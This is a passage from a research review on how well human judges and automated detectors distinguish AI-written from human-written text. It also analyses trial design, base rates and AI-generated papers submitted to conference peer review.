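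Part of this gap could come from showing the reviews in pairs. In theory, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time with single texts and 76% with pairs. Most of the tasks also had only one judge, so the differences between tasks partly reflect who judged them.

### Accuracy below chance

Judges who see no difference between human and AI texts should be right about half the time. If they are right much less often, they have noticed a difference and read it the wrong way round. In Wang and colleagues' study, one judge read single tweets in several Arabic dialects. With Levantine tweets, the judge called 14.7% of GPT-4o's tweets AI, but also 30.7% of the human ones:

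d′ = z(0.147) − z(0.307) ≈ −1.05 + 0.50 ≈ −0.5

Reversing every one of these verdicts would give a d′ of +0.5. The original result is the most extreme for any dialect and model in the study, so chance may have exaggerated it.

The 28% in Ramos's review, from 20 university instructors who judged English-to-Arabic translations, is harder to interpret because it is only a hit rate. If the instructors also called 28% of the human translations machine-made, their d′ was zero and they were just inclined to answer "human". If they called 60% of the human translations machine-made, their d′ was about −0.8, which means they noticed real differences but mistook which translations were human.

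Judges who notice a difference between two texts can draw the wrong conclusion from it if they assume that the better text must be human. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared a human and a machine translation of the same excerpt. In 28 of 30 comparisons they labelled the version they preferred as human, so their origin judgements were in effect quality ratings. They preferred the human version 19 times and were right about the origin 17 times. If AI translations improved enough for readers to prefer them in most cases, readers who judged this way would score well below 50%.

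An average score can hide the difference between judges who interpret the signs correctly and judges who interpret them backwards. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human. The results were inconclusive on average, but 16.2% of the translators clearly separated the AI stories from the human one, and almost as many got them the wrong way round. Farrell attributes the successes to analytical skill. An equally good explanation is that about a third of the translators noticed that one story was unlike the other two, and roughly half of those guessed wrongly whether a human or AI wrote it. Monotonous rhythm and contradictions in the plot tended to lead translators to the right answer, while good grammar and emotional tone often misled them.

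A panel of specialists can score at chance overall even when every member can tell the texts apart. Suppose half the panel is right 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The panel's accuracy is exactly 50%, but the second half tells the texts apart and usually mislabels them. Only the individual results would show this, so they matter for any claim that specialists are at chance.

### Training with feedback

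People who mistake signs of AI writing for signs of human writing, or the reverse, should improve once they learn which of their answers were wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. Each pair contained the real continuation of a text and one written by GPT-4o. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they were right. They averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Using the conversion for paired choices, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 and 0.2.

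For participants who got feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair and more than doubled over the session. Participants without feedback did not improve significantly, and several were consistently wrong. As a group, they did worst when they were most confident, with accuracy below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. Many seem to have assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. The group's odds of being right were almost eight times higher when that was true, compared with about three times higher for the group with feedback.

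Seventeen pairs is very little training, so 65% is not an upper limit. The student briefed on the patterns in linguistics introductions reached a d′ of 2.6, though on longer texts. General preparation may help much less. In *Can postgraduate translation students identify machine-generated text?* (2025), students struggled on average despite preparatory training, and only two reached notable accuracy. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* also describes an earlier experiment comparing three kinds of brief training, of which only worked examples had a significant effect.

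Specialists in a typical discrimination test get none of this help. The test measures their accuracy on that day, which an hour of practice with feedback might change considerably.

### Panels and single judges

By majority vote, Russell and colleagues' five experts misclassified only one of the 300 articles, an AI article by o1-pro. Since they misclassified none of the 150 human articles this way, the vote's false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 2%.

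Voting works well when each judge is usually right and the judges make different mistakes. If five independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right 59% of the time, which hardly justifies four extra readers. If each is right 28% of the time, the majority is right 14% of the time, because voting also strengthens a shared misconception.

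The five experts' judgments were close to independent because they looked for different things. Only one noticed that chatbots favour certain names, although an Emily or a Sarah appears in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. Another paid most attention to whether quotations sounded natural. In the last round, the expert who relied on slang missed every AI article, but the other four outvoted that expert each time. A panel of specialists from one field, with similar training and ideas about AI writing, would probably gain less from a vote.

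### More text and more reading

Longer samples should improve accuracy because they give the judge more evidence, as the stopping-time formula for the ideal discriminator implies. If every stretch of text adds the same amount of independent evidence, a judge's d′ grows with the square root of the length. A judge with a d′ of 0.5 on 100 words would have a d′ of about 1.6 on 1,000 words, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 79%. By the same rule, a judge who consistently interprets the evidence the wrong way round would be wrong more often on longer texts.

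Detectors are usually more accurate on longer passages. In *READER* (2026), most of the detectors tested improved a lot as passages got longer, although the study's own detector was already right more than 90% of the time on passages of under 150 tokens. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the texts one detector got wrong were shorter on average than those it got right. The AI texts it missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught, and the human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it cleared.

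Short passages also make a fixed threshold unreliable. A detector's average score per token varies more when a passage has fewer tokens. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) warns that a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on 200-token passages can have a very different rate on 20-token ones. In the simplest case, where tokens are independent and the expected score stays the same, the spread of the average scores grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 23%. Human judges might make a similar error if they need the same strength of impression to label a short abstract AI-written as to label a full paper.

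Accuracy may also depend on which part of a document the judge sees. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) found that, at equal length, the middles of human and AI texts differed more than their openings or endings. Detectors missed AI-written introductions and conclusions more often. Many of the trials with scientists used abstracts, which may be among the shortest and least revealing parts of a paper.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned specialists to judge an abstract, a section or the whole of the same paper. The effect of length is hard to isolate even within a single study. In one, the judge of Arabic tweets was right 50.1% of the time and judges of Arabic news articles scored above 90%, but the tweets were also in dialect and appeared one at a time, while the articles appeared in pairs.

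The nearest evidence on how much people read comes from *Can Humans Detect AI?*, in which judges chose between a text by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. Judges saw the first 150 words of each text and could open the rest. They opened neither in 76.3% of answers, which shows that offering longer samples does not ensure that judges read them. When they opened both, they chose the warned writer's text 54.2% of the time, almost exactly the overall rate, so the extra text made no visible difference. The fastest quarter of answers took less than 10.6 seconds each, though reading both previews properly would take over a minute, and they split almost evenly between the two writers. In slower answers, judges chose the warned writer's text 55% to 57% of the time.

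A surgeon with a 2,500-word manuscript can skim it too. Russell and colleagues' judges worked through 8 to 12 articles an hour and had to justify each verdict, which made skimming difficult. At that pace, a 5,000-word paper would take about 35 to 55 minutes. Judges could tire over a stack of such papers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* shows no sign of this, but its judges answered only about eight short pairs on average. Reading for longer may not help if the judge studies only the style. The decisive evidence in a research paper may be one impossible result on the ninth page, which a reader looking for chatbot phrases can miss.

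### Tables without their papers

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested judges on a much smaller sample, a single table of results. They had GPT-4o write papers on language processing, including results tables for experiments that never took place. Three computer science doctoral students then judged 25 of these tables and 25 from real papers, without the surrounding text. Their AUC was 0.66, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Huang, Peng and Qu call the study preliminary because it had so few participants.

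They also built a program that detects mismatches between a table's headings and its numbers. Invented tables had conventional headings but unusual digits. Numbers in real tables were more often related by simple arithmetic, as when one column reports an improvement over another. The program reached an AUC of 0.987, and 0.883 on papers by the newer GPT-5.2. It had an advantage over the students because it used all of a paper's tables together, while they saw one table at a time.

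This clue bears directly on research ability, unlike most clues to AI authorship. The fabricated tables reported experiments that nobody had run, and students of the field were only modestly good at spotting them. A system could therefore do fairly well on this test without doing any research. The rest of the paper might have helped the students, for example by describing a method that could not have produced such numbers, but the study did not include a version with the text restored.

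### What detectors find in the same text

Comparing detectors with human judges gives a rough idea of how much evidence the judges overlook. In the first round of Russell and colleagues' study, which offers the clearest comparison, four of the five detectors classified all 60 articles correctly, while non-experts who read the same articles performed close to chance.

Even short scientific passages also contain plenty of evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote them. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed single paragraphs and proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had 15 language models fill the gaps, using the rest of each paper as a guide. They trained a detector on images of the page. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it caught 93% of the paragraphs and 92% of the proofs by the most advanced models, for a d′ of about 4.5. Pangram 4, a leading commercial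 detector, caught only 32% of such proofs from the extracted text at its normal setting. *SnapJudge* examined whether the AI proofs stood out because they contained more errors or a different kind of mathematics, and rejected both explanations. The detector was evidently responding to habits of writing and layout, which a mathematician checking a proof has good reason to ignore.

Detectors miss more AI text when a model imitates a particular writer. In 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on human and AI passages. The 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, were by 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and all dated from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from plain instructions and another 297 that each imitated one of those writers.

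| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Style-matched AI passages missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Style-matched, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Style-matched, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Style-matched, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The figures for each kind of style-matched writing are based on 99 passages, so a measured miss rate of 25% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 18% to 35%. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled a passage "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the overall miss rate on style-matched text to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

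Scientific writing was the hardest kind for all three detectors, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a personal style. Even so, Pangram and GPTZero caught about three quarters of the style-matched scientific passages without flagging any of the 165 human ones, which is a d′ of about 3.4. The physicists who judged research plans had a d′ of 1.4 and the urologists 0.3, but they judged different texts, and the models weren't given an author to imitate. Epoch AI's test had no human judges, so it can't show how much of the detectors' evidence a scientist could learn to see.

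## How instructions, incentives and expected frequencies change verdicts

Judges may give different verdicts on the same texts depending on what the researchers tell them beforehand, how common they expect AI work to be, and the consequences of a mistake. Some of these conditions affect how hard judges look for evidence, while others affect only how much evidence they want before answering "AI".

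### Warned and unwarned judges

A small experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood (2026), which Ramos lists, suggests that a warning can make judges much more accurate. Twenty-one women had text conversations with a partner who was either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. Even if all 21 women contributed to both figures, the 95% intervals would be about 65% to 95% and 32% to 71%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Conversations also differ from finished research documents, which a judge cannot question.

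The warning may not have made the women any better at telling AI from humans. People with no reason to think of AI assume that they are dealing with a human, so in effect they have a very strict threshold for answering "AI". If the women's sensitivity (d′) was 2.1 in both conditions, they would be right 85% of the time on a balanced set with a neutral threshold. With a threshold so strict that they recognised only 4% of the AI partners, they would be right 52% of the time. The same sensitivity could therefore produce both figures. The hit rate and false-alarm rate for each condition would be needed to tell whether the warning changed the women's sensitivity or only their threshold.

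An unwarned judge's silence is weak evidence that a human wrote a paper, because the judge may not have considered whether an AI wrote it. Suppose that readers would recognise 80% of AI papers and wrongly flag 20% of human ones if asked, which gives a d′ of about 1.7, but that only one reader in ten thinks of the question unprompted. Unprompted readers would then voice suspicions about 8% of the AI papers and 2% of the human ones, and say nothing about the other 92% and 98%. A reader's silence would therefore multiply the odds of AI authorship by 92/98, or 0.94, while an explicit verdict of "human" would multiply them by 20/80, or 0.25.

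*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes submitting AI-written manuscripts to blind peer review as a kind of "AI scientist Turing test". But peer reviewers are usually asked to judge a paper's quality rather than its origin, so a reviewer who never mentions AI has not given a judgement about origin. The reviewer may have suspected AI and thought it irrelevant.

Unwarned trials can show whether people notice AI in everyday situations. In one experiment in *A truly human interface*, 41 adults held ten-minute conversations with chatbots after hearing only that the study was about how strangers talk. To interpret such a trial, researchers need a comparison group. Three of the 14 readers in the study by Öztürk and colleagues realised that an AI had written the manuscript they read. If another 14 had read a human manuscript and answered the same question, their answers would have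 shown how often such readers wrongly conclude that an AI wrote a manuscript.

### How common judges expect AI work to be

The base rate determines how far anyone should trust a judge's verdicts. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of "AI" verdicts that are correct = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If half of 1,000 texts are AI-made, the judge correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 100, so 80% of the "AI" verdicts are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are AI-made, the judge correctly flags 40 of them but also flags 190 of the 950 human texts, so only 40 of the 230 "AI" verdicts, or about 17%, are right.

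| Share of texts that are AI-made | "AI" verdicts that are correct | "Human" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 5% | 17% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that the judge behaves the same way whatever the base rate. A judge who knows that AI texts are rare should demand more evidence before flagging one. With the same sensitivity and a base rate of 5%, the judge would make the fewest mistakes by flagging only 18% of the AI texts and 0.5% of the human ones. Overall accuracy would be 95.5%, barely above the 95% from calling everything human. The hit rate would fall from 80% to 18% even though the AI texts were no harder to recognise, and d′ would still be about 1.7.

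Judges who don't know what share of the texts is AI-written have to assume one. In the trial by Hack and colleagues, 75% of the abstracts were AI-written, but the urologists answered "AI" in only 46% of their definite verdicts, roughly what one would expect if they had assumed an even split.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger leaning. Its experiment showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three kinds of abstract: human originals from before ChatGPT, versions that a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) had edited, and versions that the model had written from the rest of the paper. About half of the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The guessers were right in 35 of their 98 verdicts (36%), where chance is 33%. A third of the abstracts were fully AI-written, but the guessers chose that answer only ten times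 and were right in three of them.

Readers labelled 9% of the fully AI-written abstracts as "fully AI-written" (the hit rate) and gave the same label to 11% of the others (the false-alarm rate). They were very reluctant to give that answer and showed no ability to tell the two groups apart.

The base rate in real research depends on what counts as AI-made. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the mandatory AI-use statements of 160 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027. None reported using no AI. Sixty-one reported using it only for tasks such as editing, translation and literature search, while 24 reported that AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. None said that AI had done everything. By these statements, the base rate in the sample is nearly 100% if any help counts, 15% if only largely independent research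 work counts, and zero if AI must have done everything. Judges who aren't given a definition may use different ones.

### Accusations, payment and time

A false accusation can seriously harm the person accused. Akpinar and colleagues describe how the University of Minnesota expelled a PhD student in early 2025 after faculty members judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. The student said he had used AI only to check his grammar.

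A judge who takes the risk of a false accusation seriously should set a stricter threshold. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as missing an AI text, the best threshold when half the texts are AI-written is the same as when 5% are and both errors are equally bad. The judge would again recognise only 18% of the AI texts. ICLR authors who publicly accused reviewers of using AI seem to have applied a strict threshold, since they made few accusations and most appear to have been right. In an anonymous trial, a false alarm harms nobody, so the same people might answer "AI" far more readily.

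Payment can encourage judges to read carefully, but it matters what they are paid for. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder et al., 2025), 297 people edited abstracts of computer science papers, some written by humans and some by GPT-4o. Reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original, without knowing whether the edited version was originally written by a human or AI. They received $25, plus $8 if their score for one randomly chosen abstract was within 10 points, on a 100-point scale, of the median of three reviewers. Their acceptance decisions did not depend on the abstract's source.

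In an origin test, researchers know where each text came from, so they can pay judges for accuracy. Paying for agreement is reasonable for quality ratings, which have no answer key, but in an origin test it would reward judges for sharing a misconception, such as the belief that fluent text must be human. Researchers can also ask for the probability that a text is AI-made and use a *scoring rule* under which judges earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. For example, a judge could receive a dollar minus the square of the error. A judge who is 70% sure that a text is AI-made earns 79 cents on average by saying 70%, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. Researchers can also use the stated probabilities to calculate what the hit and false-alarm rates would have been at any threshold.

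Time limits and rewards for speed can make capable judges score poorly. Suppose a judge earns a dollar for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, and notices one fiftieth of the evidence in texts that contain 0.01 nats of it per token. If the researchers deduct a cent for every 100 tokens read, the judge earns most by stopping at about 62% confidence, after some 590 tokens. If they deduct a tenth of a cent, the best stopping point is about 94%, after roughly 11,700 tokens. The same judge reading the same texts would therefore be 62% accurate in one trial and 94% accurate in the other. Unpaid reviewers with many papers to read face a similar trade-off and have even less reason to keep reading.

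### The word-by-word experiment

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment for measuring the slowdown factor that would control some of these influences. After plenty of practice, volunteers would reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure of its origin. Because they would all aim for the same level of confidence, the result would be the amount of text they needed, not a percentage that depends on how long they chose to read.

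The reward for being right about 90% of the time is essential. Hack and colleagues found no detectable relationship between the urologists' confidence and their accuracy, so without the reward, a volunteer's feeling of being "90% sure" may mean very little.

The volunteers would also need to know that half of the texts are AI-made, so that they start from even odds like the ideal discriminator. A volunteer who believes that one text in twenty is AI-made is already 95% sure of "human" before reading anything and could stop at once. In the formula that Barnett and Besiroglu use for human judges, the slowdown factor shrinks the evidence but not the prior odds, so with a slowdown of 50 this volunteer would need about 147 nats of real evidence to reach even odds. At 0.01 nats per token, that is about 14,700 tokens, or more than two and a half average papers. A researcher who overlooked the volunteer's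 expectations would mistake their effect for an extremely large slowdown.

In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu described their forecasting method as not yet empirically tested. None of the trials of research texts described above measured how much text judges needed to reach a fixed confidence, so they don't provide an estimate of the slowdown factor either.

### Labels, suspicion and polish

Judges may rate a text differently if they believe AI wrote it, which matters for any trial that asks them to judge both quality and origin. An AI label can lower ratings of ordinary online content, as the title of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) indicates. The evidence on scientific work is thinner and more mixed. Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

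Akpinar and colleagues found no penalty for disclosing AI authorship to their machine learning readers. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the fully AI-written abstracts was 0.54 among readers who knew the origin and 0.51 among those who did not. For human abstracts, it was 0.78 and 0.38. Disclosure seems to have raised trust in the human abstracts and barely changed trust in the AI ones, although the groups were small. All the labels were accurate, so the experiment can't show how readers would rate a human abstract labelled as AI.

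*Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) did include false labels. It sent 366 policymakers, researchers and other users of research in 11 countries a blog post about a study. Either a researcher or ChatGPT-4 had written the post, and a statement attributed it to one or the other at random, so some attributions were false. Readers rated the AI posts slightly lower, but disclosing the AI authorship offset most of the difference. The evidence for both results is weak, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The disclosure said that the researchers had reviewed the content and took full responsibility for it, which may have reassured readers.

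AI reviewers do react to AI-use statements when the AI's role is large. Leysen and colleagues had six AI models review 150 ICLR submissions, each in several versions that differed only in the AI-use statement, although two of the models saw only some of the statements. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments led three of the six models to give significantly lower ratings. All six lowered their ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale, when told that AI had done everything. Because the papers were otherwise identical, the statements themselves caused the lower ratings.

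Suspicion can affect judgments even when individual texts carry no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when readers believed that the set included both human-written and AI-written profiles, a pattern called the Replicant Effect. Judges in a discrimination test normally have to be told that the papers are mixed, and knowing this could change how they rate quality.

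Asking about origin may also change what judges look for. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who had to guess the origin often searched for signs of a human or machine author. Readers who knew the origin commented more on whether the abstract gave numerical results and explained the research well. Researchers can avoid this by collecting quality ratings from a separate group that doesn't know about the origin question.

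The guessers disagreed about whether polished writing pointed to a human or an AI. One thought a fluent AI abstract must be by "a well educated researcher", while another attributed the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human abstract to AI. Clumsy writing was just as ambiguous, and one reader thought one such abstract came from either a non-native speaker or an AI. Such opposite errors would tend to cancel out on a panel.

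Judges who treat suspected AI use as a fault can also make AI work look worse than it is. Leysen and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues found human reviewers gave weak papers lower scores when a detector had found AI text in them, but did not do the same with strong papers. Reviewers may punish AI use only when they already have doubts about a paper, or the weak papers with AI text may have had more faults.

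### Control sets with no AI items

A control set contains only human work, but judges receive the same instructions as for the mixed set. Any "AI" verdicts are false alarms, so the set shows how much suspicion the instructions produce on their own. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* proposes that judges assess one all-human panel for every two panels that include an AI. Judges would know that any panel might contain no AI. The forum LessWrong's automated filter rejected the proposal as reliant on AI writing.

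The human papers in a mixed set provide a false-alarm rate, but the AI papers around them can affect it. Suppose judges flag as AI-written 60% of the AI papers and 15% of the human papers in a mixed set, and 35% of the papers in an all-human set. The low false-alarm rate in the mixed set would partly reflect comparison, because the human papers look more human beside obvious AI ones. A judge reading a single paper outside the test would have nothing to compare it with. If judges instead flag about 35% of the papers in every set, regardless of how many are AI-written, their verdicts depend on the instructions and not on the texts.

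A set of only human-written papers can also show whether judges treat quality as a sign of AI authorship. If they keep flagging the best human papers as AI, a high hit rate on good AI papers may only mean that they distrust good writing. The maintainers who reviewed code for METR provided a similar baseline for quality when they rejected some human fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

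An all-human set must contain only work done without AI. None of the 160 ICLR 2027 submissions reported using no AI, so researchers need papers written before ChatGPT or by authors they have watched at work. But the topics and references of older papers may reveal their age. An all-human set also can't measure sensitivity, because it contains no AI items for judges to find.

### What would make a failure informative

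A failure to discriminate is stronger evidence about the AI when the trial has excluded the other likely explanations. The table lists design features that would help exclude them.

| Design feature | Explanation of failure that it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Judges know that AI wrote some texts, and what counts as AI-written | They never considered the question, or answered a different one |
| A coin toss decides the origin of each text, and judges know this | They assumed that AI texts were rare, or tried to fill a quota |
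| A scoring rule pays for accurate probabilities, with no penalty for reading time | They did not try, or feared making an accusation |
| Judges practise with feedback on texts from the same system | They relied on false beliefs about AI writing |
| Texts match in length, format and source material | Superficial differences misled them |
| Some texts are obviously AI-made | They were not paying attention |
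| Researchers report each judge's results and use an equivalence test | Opposite errors cancelled out, or the sample was too small |

Like the "AI did everything" statement used by Leysen and colleagues, the obvious AI texts are a positive control, a case that any attentive reviewer should react to. If judges miss these texts too, their failure to detect the others is not evidence about the AI. Researchers should analyse the obvious texts separately, because including them in the main result would inflate the judges' sensitivity.

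The coin toss prevents a judge from reasoning that the next text must be AI because the last three were human. When the number of each kind is fixed, judges can gain or lose accuracy by counting their earlier verdicts, as the physicist who had "already selected two humans" may have done.

Researchers should also give the same texts to a trained detector and to strong AI judges. If these can tell AI work from human work when the experts can't, the texts contain distinguishing signs that the experts did not use. If they all fail, the AI has come much closer to matching human work in everything the texts reveal.

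## AI-generated papers submitted to real peer review

Several teams have submitted AI-generated papers to real conferences. Conference reviewers have more reason to be critical than volunteers in an experiment, because accepted papers carry the venue's name. But they judge whether a paper is good enough to accept, rather than whether an AI wrote it. A single acceptance can also depend heavily on luck and on people's choice of which paper to submit.

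### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026) describes the best-documented case. A team from Sakana AI and several universities built The AI Scientist, a system that does machine learning research. It proposes ideas and discards those that are too close to published work. It then writes code, tries many variants of an experiment, continues from the most promising ones, and writes up the results as a paper.

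The team gave the system the theme of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop that covers the limitations of deep learning and welcomes negative results. With the agreement of the organisers and ICLR's leadership, the team submitted three papers. No human edited the papers, but the team chose them from a much larger output, keeping one item per paper at each stage in the table.

| Topic of the paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Result |
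|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Scored 6, 7 and 6 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

The team dropped ideas that did not fit the workshop or looked too hard for the system, experiments whose code failed or did not test the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or figures. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team submitted the three papers it thought were best, allowing for some diversity. The team argues that the system would have produced the same three papers without filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but if the team had submitted all 37 write-ups, the share good enough for the workshop would probably have been well below one in three.

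The workshop's reviewers read 43 papers, knowing that three might be AI-generated but not which three. The paper on compositional regularisation received an average score of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as both sides had agreed beforehand. Sakana AI notes that the organisers therefore skipped their final review and could in theory still have rejected the paper.

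The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team reviewed the three papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference.

The successful paper tests whether a neural network trained on arithmetic expressions copes better with new combinations of symbols if it is penalized for representing successive symbols very differently. The penalty did not help and sometimes made the results worse. In its own review, the team found no convincing reason why the penalty should have worked. The team also found that unclear wording could lead readers to think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence), when it applied to the representations of the input symbols.

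One of the workshop's reviewers seems to have made that mistake. Their summary describes a penalty on the hidden state, yet they scored the paper 7 and said they were confident in their assessment. Another reviewer scored it 6 and chose a confidence level that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Both reviews are in the supplement to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

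When the team examined the code, it found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. This matters for the paper's main finding because if the penalty had raised accuracy by ten percentage points on new examples and not at all on familiar ones, the test would have shown a gain of only about four points. Neither of the two reviews mentions this possibility, and a reader of the four-page paper would have had little chance of noticing the overlap.

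### Why this was a test of acceptance

The team calls the submission a version of an "AI scientist Turing test", but the workshop's reviewers scored each paper's quality and did not have to judge its origin. The scores provide neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate d′ from them.

The organisers could have added a question about authorship to the review form, but it would have produced little evidence. Three reviewers for each of the three AI papers would have given only nine verdicts on AI papers. The reviewers also knew that AI papers made up at most about 7% of the total, so "human" would have been the safest answer for almost every paper.

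The result needs to be compared with the workshop's usual acceptance rate of 70%. If each of the three papers had that chance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, at least one would get in about 27% of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore too little evidence to tell whether the system's papers were as good as the average submission or much worse. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* quotes Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, as saying that a "mediocre graduate student" could have done as well at a workshop with that acceptance rate.

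### Later submissions

Papers by two other systems went through peer review at ICLR 2025 workshops at about the same time. One of the systems was Autoscience's Carl. According to Sakana AI, a competitor, humans wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. The papers went to a "tiny papers" track, which had lower requirements than most workshops and accepted them even though the reviewers, on average, recommended rejection.

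The other system, Zochi, later passed a much harder test. Its developer, Intology, submitted one of Zochi's papers to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%. In an announcement that a forum user reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology reports that the paper got a final score of 4 from the senior reviewer who summed up the reviews, placing it in the top 8.2% of submissions. Luck is a less likely explanation for a score that high than for the acceptance of a borderline paper.

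The paper presents a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Humans supplied only the general research area, and Intology credits Zochi with choosing the direction, designing the method, running the experiments and writing the text. Humans made the figures, fixed formatting and minor writing errors, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to the reviewers. Workshop reviewers had already accepted an earlier version.

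Intology nevertheless describes Zochi as having passed peer review "independently", which is hard to accept given the human checks. If the staff had found a serious bug, they would presumably have fixed it or held the paper back, and the ACL reviewers would never have seen it. Replies to reviewers can also change scores, and writing them requires an understanding of the work that Zochi did not have to demonstrate. Intology does not say in the announcement whether the reviewers knew about the AI's role. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi and its developers could together produce a strong paper, but weaker evidence of what Zochi could do alone.

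Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI to be the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI models reviewed each complete submission, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 then went to a human expert. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

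Everyone knew that the papers were AI-led, so the conference could not test whether reviewers would notice. It also had no human-led papers for comparison, so acceptance showed only that a paper was among the better AI-led ones. In the first stage, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the papers that human experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.7 points. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper included only the favourable results.

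The organisers also asked how much of each paper was the AI's work. Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. These shares imply that about 7 of 59 such papers (12%) were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input. They may be right, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if human input made no difference. The counts are also uncertain, because *The Denario project* (2025), which describes an AI scientist system with a paper at the conference, reports that only five fully AI-generated papers were accepted. Denario's developers thought their own accepted paper, produced on a laptop from a very limited dataset, would need improvements before they could consider submitting it to a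 journal.

A paper accepted at a main conference in 2026 also involved substantial human work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped extend a method for training neural networks. The system's developers submitted one paper to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a talk after external peer review. Researchers had thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript before submission, and they stress that humans produced it with the system as a tool, so the acceptance doesn't show how good a paper the system could produce unaided.

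Conference rules help explain why such mixed cases are common. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. A team that wants to test such a paper there must get special permission or break the rules, and a team that breaks them has a reason not to report the result.

Some developers use AI reviewers instead. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) reports that AI reviewers gave an autonomous system's papers higher average ratings than human papers from leading conferences. Such a lead may partly reflect the AI reviewers' own preferences, since Liu and colleagues found that AI judges preferred AI-written research plans that physicists rated no better than human ones. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 37 AI-generated papers through the automated review process of a 2025 conference on AI scientists, which accepted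 ten. Three human experts then reviewed each of the ten and were much more critical.

### How much reviewers disagree

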